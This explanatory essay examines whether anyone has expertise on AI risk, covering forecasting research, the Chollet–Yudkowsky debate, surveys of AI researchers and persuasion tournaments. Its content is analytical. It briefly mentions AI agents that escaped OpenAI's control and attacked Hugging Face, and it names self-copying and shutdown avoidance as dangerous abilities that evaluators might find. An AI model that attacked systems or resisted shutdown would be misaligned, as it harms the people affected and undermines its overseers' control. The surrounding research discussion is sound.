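
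People can't tell whether they have met these conditions from how confident they feel. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he was convinced he could see who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Forecasts about AI could similarly affect the outcomes used to judge them. A company that predicts rapid progress may attract the money that makes progress rapid, and a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look like a false alarm.

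These conditions apply to intuition, which the argument about AI doesn't fully replace with reasoning. A mathematician can prove something new without any feedback from the world, but this argument isn't a proof, so someone has to judge how plausible each premise is. When Carlsmith gave one of his premises a 40% chance, he couldn't calculate the figure, so he had to rely on the kind of judgement Kahneman and Klein were writing about.

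### What each group has had feedback on

Several professions have some claim to expertise on advanced AI.

| Group | What they have had feedback on | What they have had no feedback on |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Whether a training method works, often within days | How systems far more capable than people would behave |
| Psychologists who measure intelligence | How well test scores predict people's results at school and work | Minds outside the human range |
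| Students of animal minds | What different species can learn and solve | Whether differences between brains tell us anything about computers |
| Economists | How earlier technologies changed output and jobs | A technology that could take over research itself |
| Forecasters | Questions that resolve within months or a few years | Questions that resolve decades later |
| AI safety researchers | How present systems behave in tests | Whether their methods would work on a system that could outwit them |

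Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but bad at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People who are right about one task risk feeling equally sure about a related one. A machine-learning researcher who has correctly predicted the results of a hundred training runs may feel qualified to say what AI will do to the world by 2050, but those predictions didn't test the ability to forecast AI's effects on the world.

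Researchers who study animal minds have perhaps the most relevant example, since humans have far more power than chimpanzees but brains only about three times as large. But this is a single case, and these researchers disagree about how much of the difference in power comes from individual cleverness and how much from language and shared culture. AI safety researchers know the argument for AI risk best, but their agreement is weak evidence for it, because people who find it unconvincing rarely join the field.

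When cues are weak, a simple statistical formula often predicts better than a professional. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better in 63, professionals did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But building such a formula requires many similar cases with known outcomes, and an unprecedented technology doesn't have any.

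### What intelligence means

The people in the table don't agree on what they are trying to predict. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter summarised it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

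The definition of intelligence affects the argument about AI. If intelligence means achieving goals, a highly intelligent machine has goals by definition, which makes it easier to assume that it would seek resources. But a system could do well on an intelligence test without pursuing anything after the test. Drexler, who proposed the self-copying nanomachines, prefers to treat intelligence as a resource for solving problems. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he separates learning from doing. The two always go together in a healthy person, but developers usually train an AI system first and use it afterwards. He complains that much of the writing on AI safety assumes the system will keep modifying itself while in use.

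It may also be a mistake to put minds on a single scale, with mice at one end and superintelligence at the other. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. If AI develops this way, there may be no single moment when it reaches human level. It could become dangerously good at hacking decades before it could run a kitchen, so the date that matters for safety may come well before AI can do everything.

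### Chollet and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, an engineer who created widely used machine-learning software, published an essay in 2017 called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky responded to most of it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

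Chollet's boldest claim was that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that most of these possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He gave the example of a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of another head at

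(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. The rule can't beat guessing if the coin is fair, but it adapts to any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always says 73%. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin kept landing heads, tails, tails in that order. In this sense people are more general than octopuses, and something could be more general than people. Yudkowsky was clearly right on this point, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected to Chollet's use of the theorem, which he called trivial.

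Chollet's other arguments are harder to dismiss. He wrote that a mind depends on its surroundings, and that a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could have achieved little. Grace later made a similar argument about a Stone Age genius. Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world today. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all nearly the same, so the differences between people show little about what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be wrong to infer from this that no human can.

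His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself for three days and then surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. If a program could do that with Go, he saw no strong reason why another couldn't do it with scientific research. But AlphaGo Zero had ideal conditions for becoming an expert, because the rules of Go never change and every game ends with a clear winner. A program doing biology research would have to wait for cells to grow. Neither man had a way to measure how much a faster mind could do while it waited. That question is a crux, meaning its answer would change people's views on the larger dispute.

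Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are common and never explode. Better robots make better robots, and scientists use discoveries to make more discoveries, but he said bottlenecks keep progress roughly linear. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's claim that nothing complex grows exponentially, but an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Yudkowsky accepted that science had recently advanced at a roughly steady rate, and blamed bureaucracy. The elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues later used are a better way to approach the dispute, because people can try to measure them.

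Chollet did not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, since several of his arguments would also imply that humans couldn't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said he was testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion, so readers should become less sure that one is impossible but not confident that one will happen. Appealing to authority wouldn't help. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the idea of an explosion, lists Bostrom, David Chalmers and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff among its defenders and says that a minority of AI researchers accept it.

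### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the concept of intelligence has confused the whole debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and propose to discuss capability and power instead. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. People have gained power mainly through tools and institutions, while their brains have stayed much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think an AI system should be compared with people who use AI systems, and they see no useful sense in which the AI system alone would be more intelligent.

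Society can limit what AI does without limiting how capable it is. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and laws and customers limit what a system may do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system couldn't remove such limits by improving its own design. They think controlling AI doesn't look especially hard, and they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

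This is a good objection to assuming that a more intelligent AI system would be able to take over. But the limits work only if people keep control of the tools, which OpenAI failed to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An AI system that could obtain money, computers and helpers by itself would have gained power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, however people described its intelligence.

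*ai is not normal technology* objects to a different step, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will continue the pattern of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that it will unless there is specific evidence against it. Their opponents compare AI to the arrival of a new species. This is the reference class problem again, because expertise in electricity or evolution doesn't show which of the two AI will resemble.

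Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually frank about how hard the disagreement is to settle. They think people may not be able to agree on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been built, even after it has. AGI usually means AI that is about as capable as people across most tasks. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. But they have made some testable predictions, such as that AI won't forecast elections and similar events meaningfully better than teams of trained people.

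### Whether GPT-6 Astra showed general intelligence

In September 2026, a test called ARC-AGI-3 gave people a chance to find out whether they could recognise general intelligence. It belongs to a series that began with puzzles Chollet designed in 2019. The test puts an AI system into a simple, unfamiliar game without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve essentially all of the games. When ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored less than 1%.

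On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two scores for it, each from a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets any model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. With the second harness, the model needed fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of the levels.

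OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI. Three days later, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips used to train it, announced that AGI had arrived. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself said that a near-perfect score on its games doesn't prove this, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), he later judged that it might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

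Much of this disagreement is about what "artificial general intelligence" means. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, and largely on its own. By that standard, a more relevant result is Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step office work, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. If general intelligence instead means learning unfamiliar games quickly, Astra has nearly reached or passed the human level.

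The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% raises the question of whether the harness is part of the intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats it as separate. But Chollet argued in 2017 that human intelligence lies largely in our tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same. On their view, nobody should object to a machine having a good memory system. The answer depends partly on why someone is asking. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because each model gets the same harness. The higher score is more relevant to risk, because anyone using Astra for a difficult task would give it the best harness available.

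Everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Brockman was selling the model and Huang was selling the chips. Marcus had argued for years that AI needed symbolic models of the world, and he said the result vindicated him. They all had the same two scores, but they couldn't tell from these how Astra would handle problems outside the games.

### Asking the researchers

Even if no single person is an expert, the average of many researchers' judgements might be informative. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has run several large surveys. For its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it contacted researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) responded.

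The survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do this for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would choose to do. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%, alongside the results of a similar survey from 2022.

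| Question | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| When could machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 2060 | 2047 |
| When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task they should be able to do every occupation. Yet the answer about occupations was 69 years later. Perhaps people who think of a nurse or a judge notice difficulties that they miss when they think of "tasks". Whatever the reason, the researchers can't have had a settled view of the date if rewording the question changed their answer that much. Both answers also shifted after a single year of news, by 13 years and 48 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of 296 researchers, found a similar shift. In 2016, researchers had given AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2059, but by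 2019 they gave it the same chance by 2034.

The answers about extinction had the same problem. When AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. It asked other respondents for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. Their median answer was 10%, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

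The response rate adds another uncertainty. The true share would be only about 6% to 8% if none of the researchers who ignored the survey would have given a probability as high as 10%, and more than 90% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the answers alone where the true share falls between them. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) print the letter they had sent to the hundred most-cited AI researchers more than ten years earlier. In it, they warned that their results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered, but 29 of the hundred did.

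Surveys show that concern about extinction isn't confined to a few eccentrics, but many researchers don't share it, so it is wrong to claim that the experts all agree. The surveys don't show that 5% is a good estimate, because asking thousands of people doesn't make up for their lack of feedback on the question. Averaging their answers removes errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves the ones they share.

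A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly and giving them a more precise definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this would happen, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts.

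The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held both of their median views, an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' date is close to the experts', which is mildly reassuring because superforecasters have shown skill at something similar. But that skill has been tested only over months and a few years, and both groups had read much the same news. The feedback so far has mostly pointed to faster progress than forecast, and the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert has been substantially underestimating AI progress.

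### How well people have forecast technology decades ahead

Some technology forecasts are now old enough to check. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century, including pocket telephones, home computers that communicate with the outside world, artificial moons to light up the night, and human hibernation. In 2002, Richard Albright had judges score the list. They thought that slightly fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

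Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing, where components had become cheaper and more powerful year after year. Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends, but they had nothing similar for hibernation. This gives some support to predictions of AI's abilities that extend present trends, but less to predictions about what happens once AI exceeds people, since no trend has reached that point yet.

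Predictions of when machines would match human intelligence have been much less accurate than predictions about the machines themselves. In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. He was wrong by at least forty years, though few people have been better qualified to judge. Simon had helped to found AI research and would later win a Nobel Prize in economics. He was also a leading authority on human expertise, and Kahneman and Klein adopted his definition of intuition.

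Such forecasts are harder to score than they seem. Kahn and Wiener predicted "some control of weather and/or climate". Aircraft can sometimes make a cloud rain, so one judge could mark the prediction correct and another could mark it wrong. "Very likely" is vague too. If it meant 90%, getting fewer than half right was a serious failure. But if only one in ten imaginable innovations arrives within 33 years, choosing a list in which nearly half arrived took skill. To decide between these assessments, a judge would need to know what an uninformed person would have predicted in 1967.

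Selection makes the forecasting record even harder to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the AI scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast in 2021 of what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but say it was mostly wrong about the effects on society, which Kokotajlo has conceded. But suppose 200 people published such forecasts and each had a 1% chance of looking that accurate through luck. There would be an 87% chance that at least one would look that accurate, and people would remember that one. Kokotajlo may well have real skill, which could be tested by scoring the predictions he has made since.

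Luke Muehlhauser reviewed studies of long-range forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy. He found that most of the forecasts were too vague to score reliably, that very few included probabilities, and that nobody knew how difficult they had been. He concluded that we can learn very little from these studies about how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead, which is different from finding that they can't.

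The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on questions with clear answers and then waiting for the outcomes. Kahneman and Klein summarise his early results as showing that highly educated specialists predicted long-term political events no better than untrained people who read newspapers. They concluded that the task was impossible because too much depends on accidents. For instance, nobody can say what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

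Later results were less bleak. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would lie up to 25 years later. Both change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders, so expertise can help over 25 years on some questions. A country's attempts to build a bomb take many years and leave visible signs. Specialists had also seen several countries go through that process, whereas nobody has seen a society go through the arrival of machines more capable than its members.

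### Relying on partial experts

It is reasonable to reply that partial expertise is still better than none. A machine-learning researcher's guess about 2050 may be poor, but it probably isn't worse than a shopkeeper's. This suggests asking each group about the premises it has had feedback on. Machine-learning researchers could say how often training produces behaviour that nobody wanted, and economists could say whether AI is speeding up research. Scholars of institutions could contribute too. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi complain in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that people writing about AGI imagine it simply dissolving human institutions.

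Biologists made progress on recombinant DNA when they consulted infectious disease specialists at Falmouth, because the danger depended on things those specialists had studied for decades. With AI, different groups of experts can cover parts of the argument, but the central questions, such as whether a system that outperforms people at research could also outmanoeuvre governments, concern things none of them has observed.

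Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, a technique Klein devised for project teams. The members imagine their plan has already failed, and each takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more objections when they treat the failure as a fact. A safety researcher could imagine that it is 2060 and AI has never threatened anyone, and a sceptic could imagine that AI has taken control. The exercise might show them which premises they had never seriously doubted, though it wouldn't give either of them any feedback.

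Because there are no experts, a famous scientist can't ask people to take either a warning of extinction or a reassurance on trust. People often apply this only to the warnings. They point out that nobody has ever studied a superintelligent machine, conclude that the alarm is speculation, and then accept a reassuring forecast from someone who hasn't studied one either.

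## Experiments on whether arguments change informed people's minds

Even if nobody is an expert on the future of AI, people who disagree about it might get closer to the truth by arguing, because whoever has the better argument could persuade the others. This does happen with some problems. Suppose Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Many people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

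In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier studied problems whose answers anyone can check by following the reasoning. When they gave people an argument against their answer, many switched to the right answer, but hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In groups, a member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. For problems like these, being convinced is strong evidence that an answer is right.

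Debate can also help when people start with opposing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change judged factual claims about those subjects. Hearing two AI advisers argue against each other helped them more than hearing a single adviser, who argued for the right answer only half the time. Researchers could measure this because they knew the right answers, which nobody knows for questions about human extinction.

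### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, to test whether discussion would bring people's views on such questions closer together. According to Bridget Williams, who helped write up the results, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

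The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next they joined mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its own forecasts. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that helped other participants forecast better.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the event for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which Tetlock and two colleagues recommended in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022). Each participant gives a forecast and also predicts the median forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. A participant who puts a risk at 10% but expects the experts' median to be 3% should give both numbers, and scores well if that median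 turns out to be 3%. The idea is that if other people are trying to be accurate, predicting their answers is a bit like predicting the truth.

The method can't detect an error that everyone shares, and it gives an advantage to people who know the other participants. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting the opinions of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' opinions. Within both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. But nobody has shown that people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting the distant future, so the scores don't establish that the lower estimates are more accurate.

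The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. By Bayes' rule, a superforecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to move from 0.38% to 3%, and four months of discussion didn't provide it. The groups were closer on priorities, since both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks.

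### Which group has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

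| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent. But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

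The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

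Participants in both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

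The institute had hoped to use people's short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust. But the correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range views was close to zero for every risk it examined. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score and could hide a weak correlation. For now, the scores are no reason to prefer the 3% estimate to the 0.38% estimate.

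Even knowing how fast AI will progress might not settle the dispute. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts gave 6%, compared with 2%. So even if both groups had been sure that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate would still have been six times as high.

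### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were about the long run.

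The difference between short- and long-range forecasts is weak support for this explanation. Anyone who accepted the argument about AI for good reasons would show the same difference, because the danger is supposed to arise only once systems are far more capable than people. The worried people's overestimates of how worried others were are better evidence of bias, though they could also come from having mostly worried colleagues. Confirmation-seeking could also explain why the superforecasters didn't change their minds, but both findings concern only the people who were worried.

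Participants suggested more mundane reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind about something so complicated in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A superforecaster who was worried about AI complained elsewhere that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, which left little time for the main points of disagreement.

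The experts were also an unusual group. About half of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9%. Effective altruists had been discussing AI risk for years, so many of these experts had probably heard the main arguments before. People who have already taken an argument into account have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again, so some of the stubbornness may have been rational.

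The size of the gap is uncertain too, because people are bad at putting numbers on very small chances. In a survey of college graduates that ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less than the public, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had a view. But even a much smaller effect could matter, because the superforecasters' and experts' medians differ by a factor of eight.

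### A second attempt with 22 people

If tiredness or misunderstandings had kept people from changing their minds, a smaller and more intensive project should have worked better. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 and released a summary in 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

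According to the summary, the project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about such a catastrophe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended these experts. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

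They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and talking online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the worried group's median estimate had fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this change had little to do with the discussion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

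The institute also asked them to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

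An invented example shows why even a good crux may do so little. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25%, and would move to 30% if METR found such abilities by 2030 and to 20% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%, and would move to 3.4% if METR found them and to 0.4% if it didn't. The two start 24 points apart. If METR found the abilities, the sceptic's estimate would more than triple, but the gap would grow to 26.6 points. If it didn't, the gap would shrink only to 19.6 points.

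For both groups, another of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would take such a change as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared. It also means each person may be waiting for the others to change their minds first.

### How far to trust an argument with many steps

The two groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest.

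| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance within 1,000 years of extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being because of AI | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

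Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and how bad things would get. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. The same choice of reference class divides Narayanan and Kapoor from their critics.

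They also differed over multi-step arguments, whose conclusions depend on several premises all being true. The worried participants were willing to give such arguments weight. The sceptics doubted that these arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted to see real demonstrations of danger. Karnofsky's distinction between sequence thinking and cluster thinking describes a similar difference. Discussion is unlikely to resolve the disagreement easily, because a case for trusting multi-step arguments would probably be a multi-step argument itself. The institute suggests a different kind of test, which is to check whether people who trust such arguments make better forecasts.

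But distrust of long arguments can't by itself justify an estimate as low as 0.12%. Suppose a sceptic accepts that if the argument about AI is sound, there is a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The argument-failure formula then implies that the argument can have no more than a 0.2% chance of being sound, since

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

Distrust of long arguments doesn't by itself justify being 99.8% sure that this one is wrong. To get down to 0.12%, the sceptics needed positive reasons to think that a catastrophe was unlikely this century, even if much of the argument was right. Their reasons included the difficulty of killing everyone and how long they expected AI to take to far surpass people. But these are also arguments about the future, and nobody has tested them much better than the arguments the sceptics distrusted.

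Eleven people on each side are too few to show how often discussion like this changes minds. If it persuaded one sceptic in ten, a group of eleven would contain no converts about 31% of the time, and a single convert would barely affect the median. The institute also chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the results provide little evidence about informed people who are undecided.

Even a small sample can show that the worried group's argument isn't demonstrable in the way the Linda puzzle is. If it were, the sceptics should have seen that it was right after 80 hours of work, as people do with the puzzle after a minute or two. The sceptics' case for safety isn't demonstrable in this way either, since it failed to convince the worried group. Either side could still be right, because an argument can be sound even if nobody can demonstrate it yet.

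### What the two sides disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied a larger group of people without bringing them together. It used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI to find claims that couldn't both be true, and identified the basic disagreements behind them.

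About 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, 19% were about present facts, and 11% were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and that good AI systems can counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks people won't be able to control systems that modify themselves, and that there will be no second chance after a disaster.

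Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the results depend on how accurately the models interpreted what the guests said. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but deciding whether a disagreement is about causes or values is harder than extracting an argument. The adversarial collaboration provides some independent support, since its participants also disagreed mainly about what would happen.

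Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. A general distrust of multi-step arguments should therefore count against both sides almost equally. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, all of them would be true about 54% of the time for the average pessimistic conclusion and 56% for the average optimistic one.

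Koçak and colleagues find these results somewhat hopeful, because research can narrow disputes about causes and accumulating evidence can settle forecasts. That seems right for their other topics, such as jobs, where economists will be able to observe the outcome. People can learn about extinction risk from smaller failures and from tests of AI systems, but the participants in the adversarial collaboration couldn't find any result before 2030 that they expected to bring their views much closer together.

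### Newcomers at a lecture

Arguments about AI risk do change some people's minds. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

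The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose between broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

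Before the event, people with more and less knowledge of the subject gave similar estimates, and afterwards the newcomers tended to give higher ones. If the newcomers had been learning something the experts already knew, their estimates should have started out different from the experts' and moved towards them. So it seems more likely that some newcomers gave the argument more weight than they would have if they had known the objections better. But there were only 15 newcomers and ten experts, so chance could account for much of this pattern.

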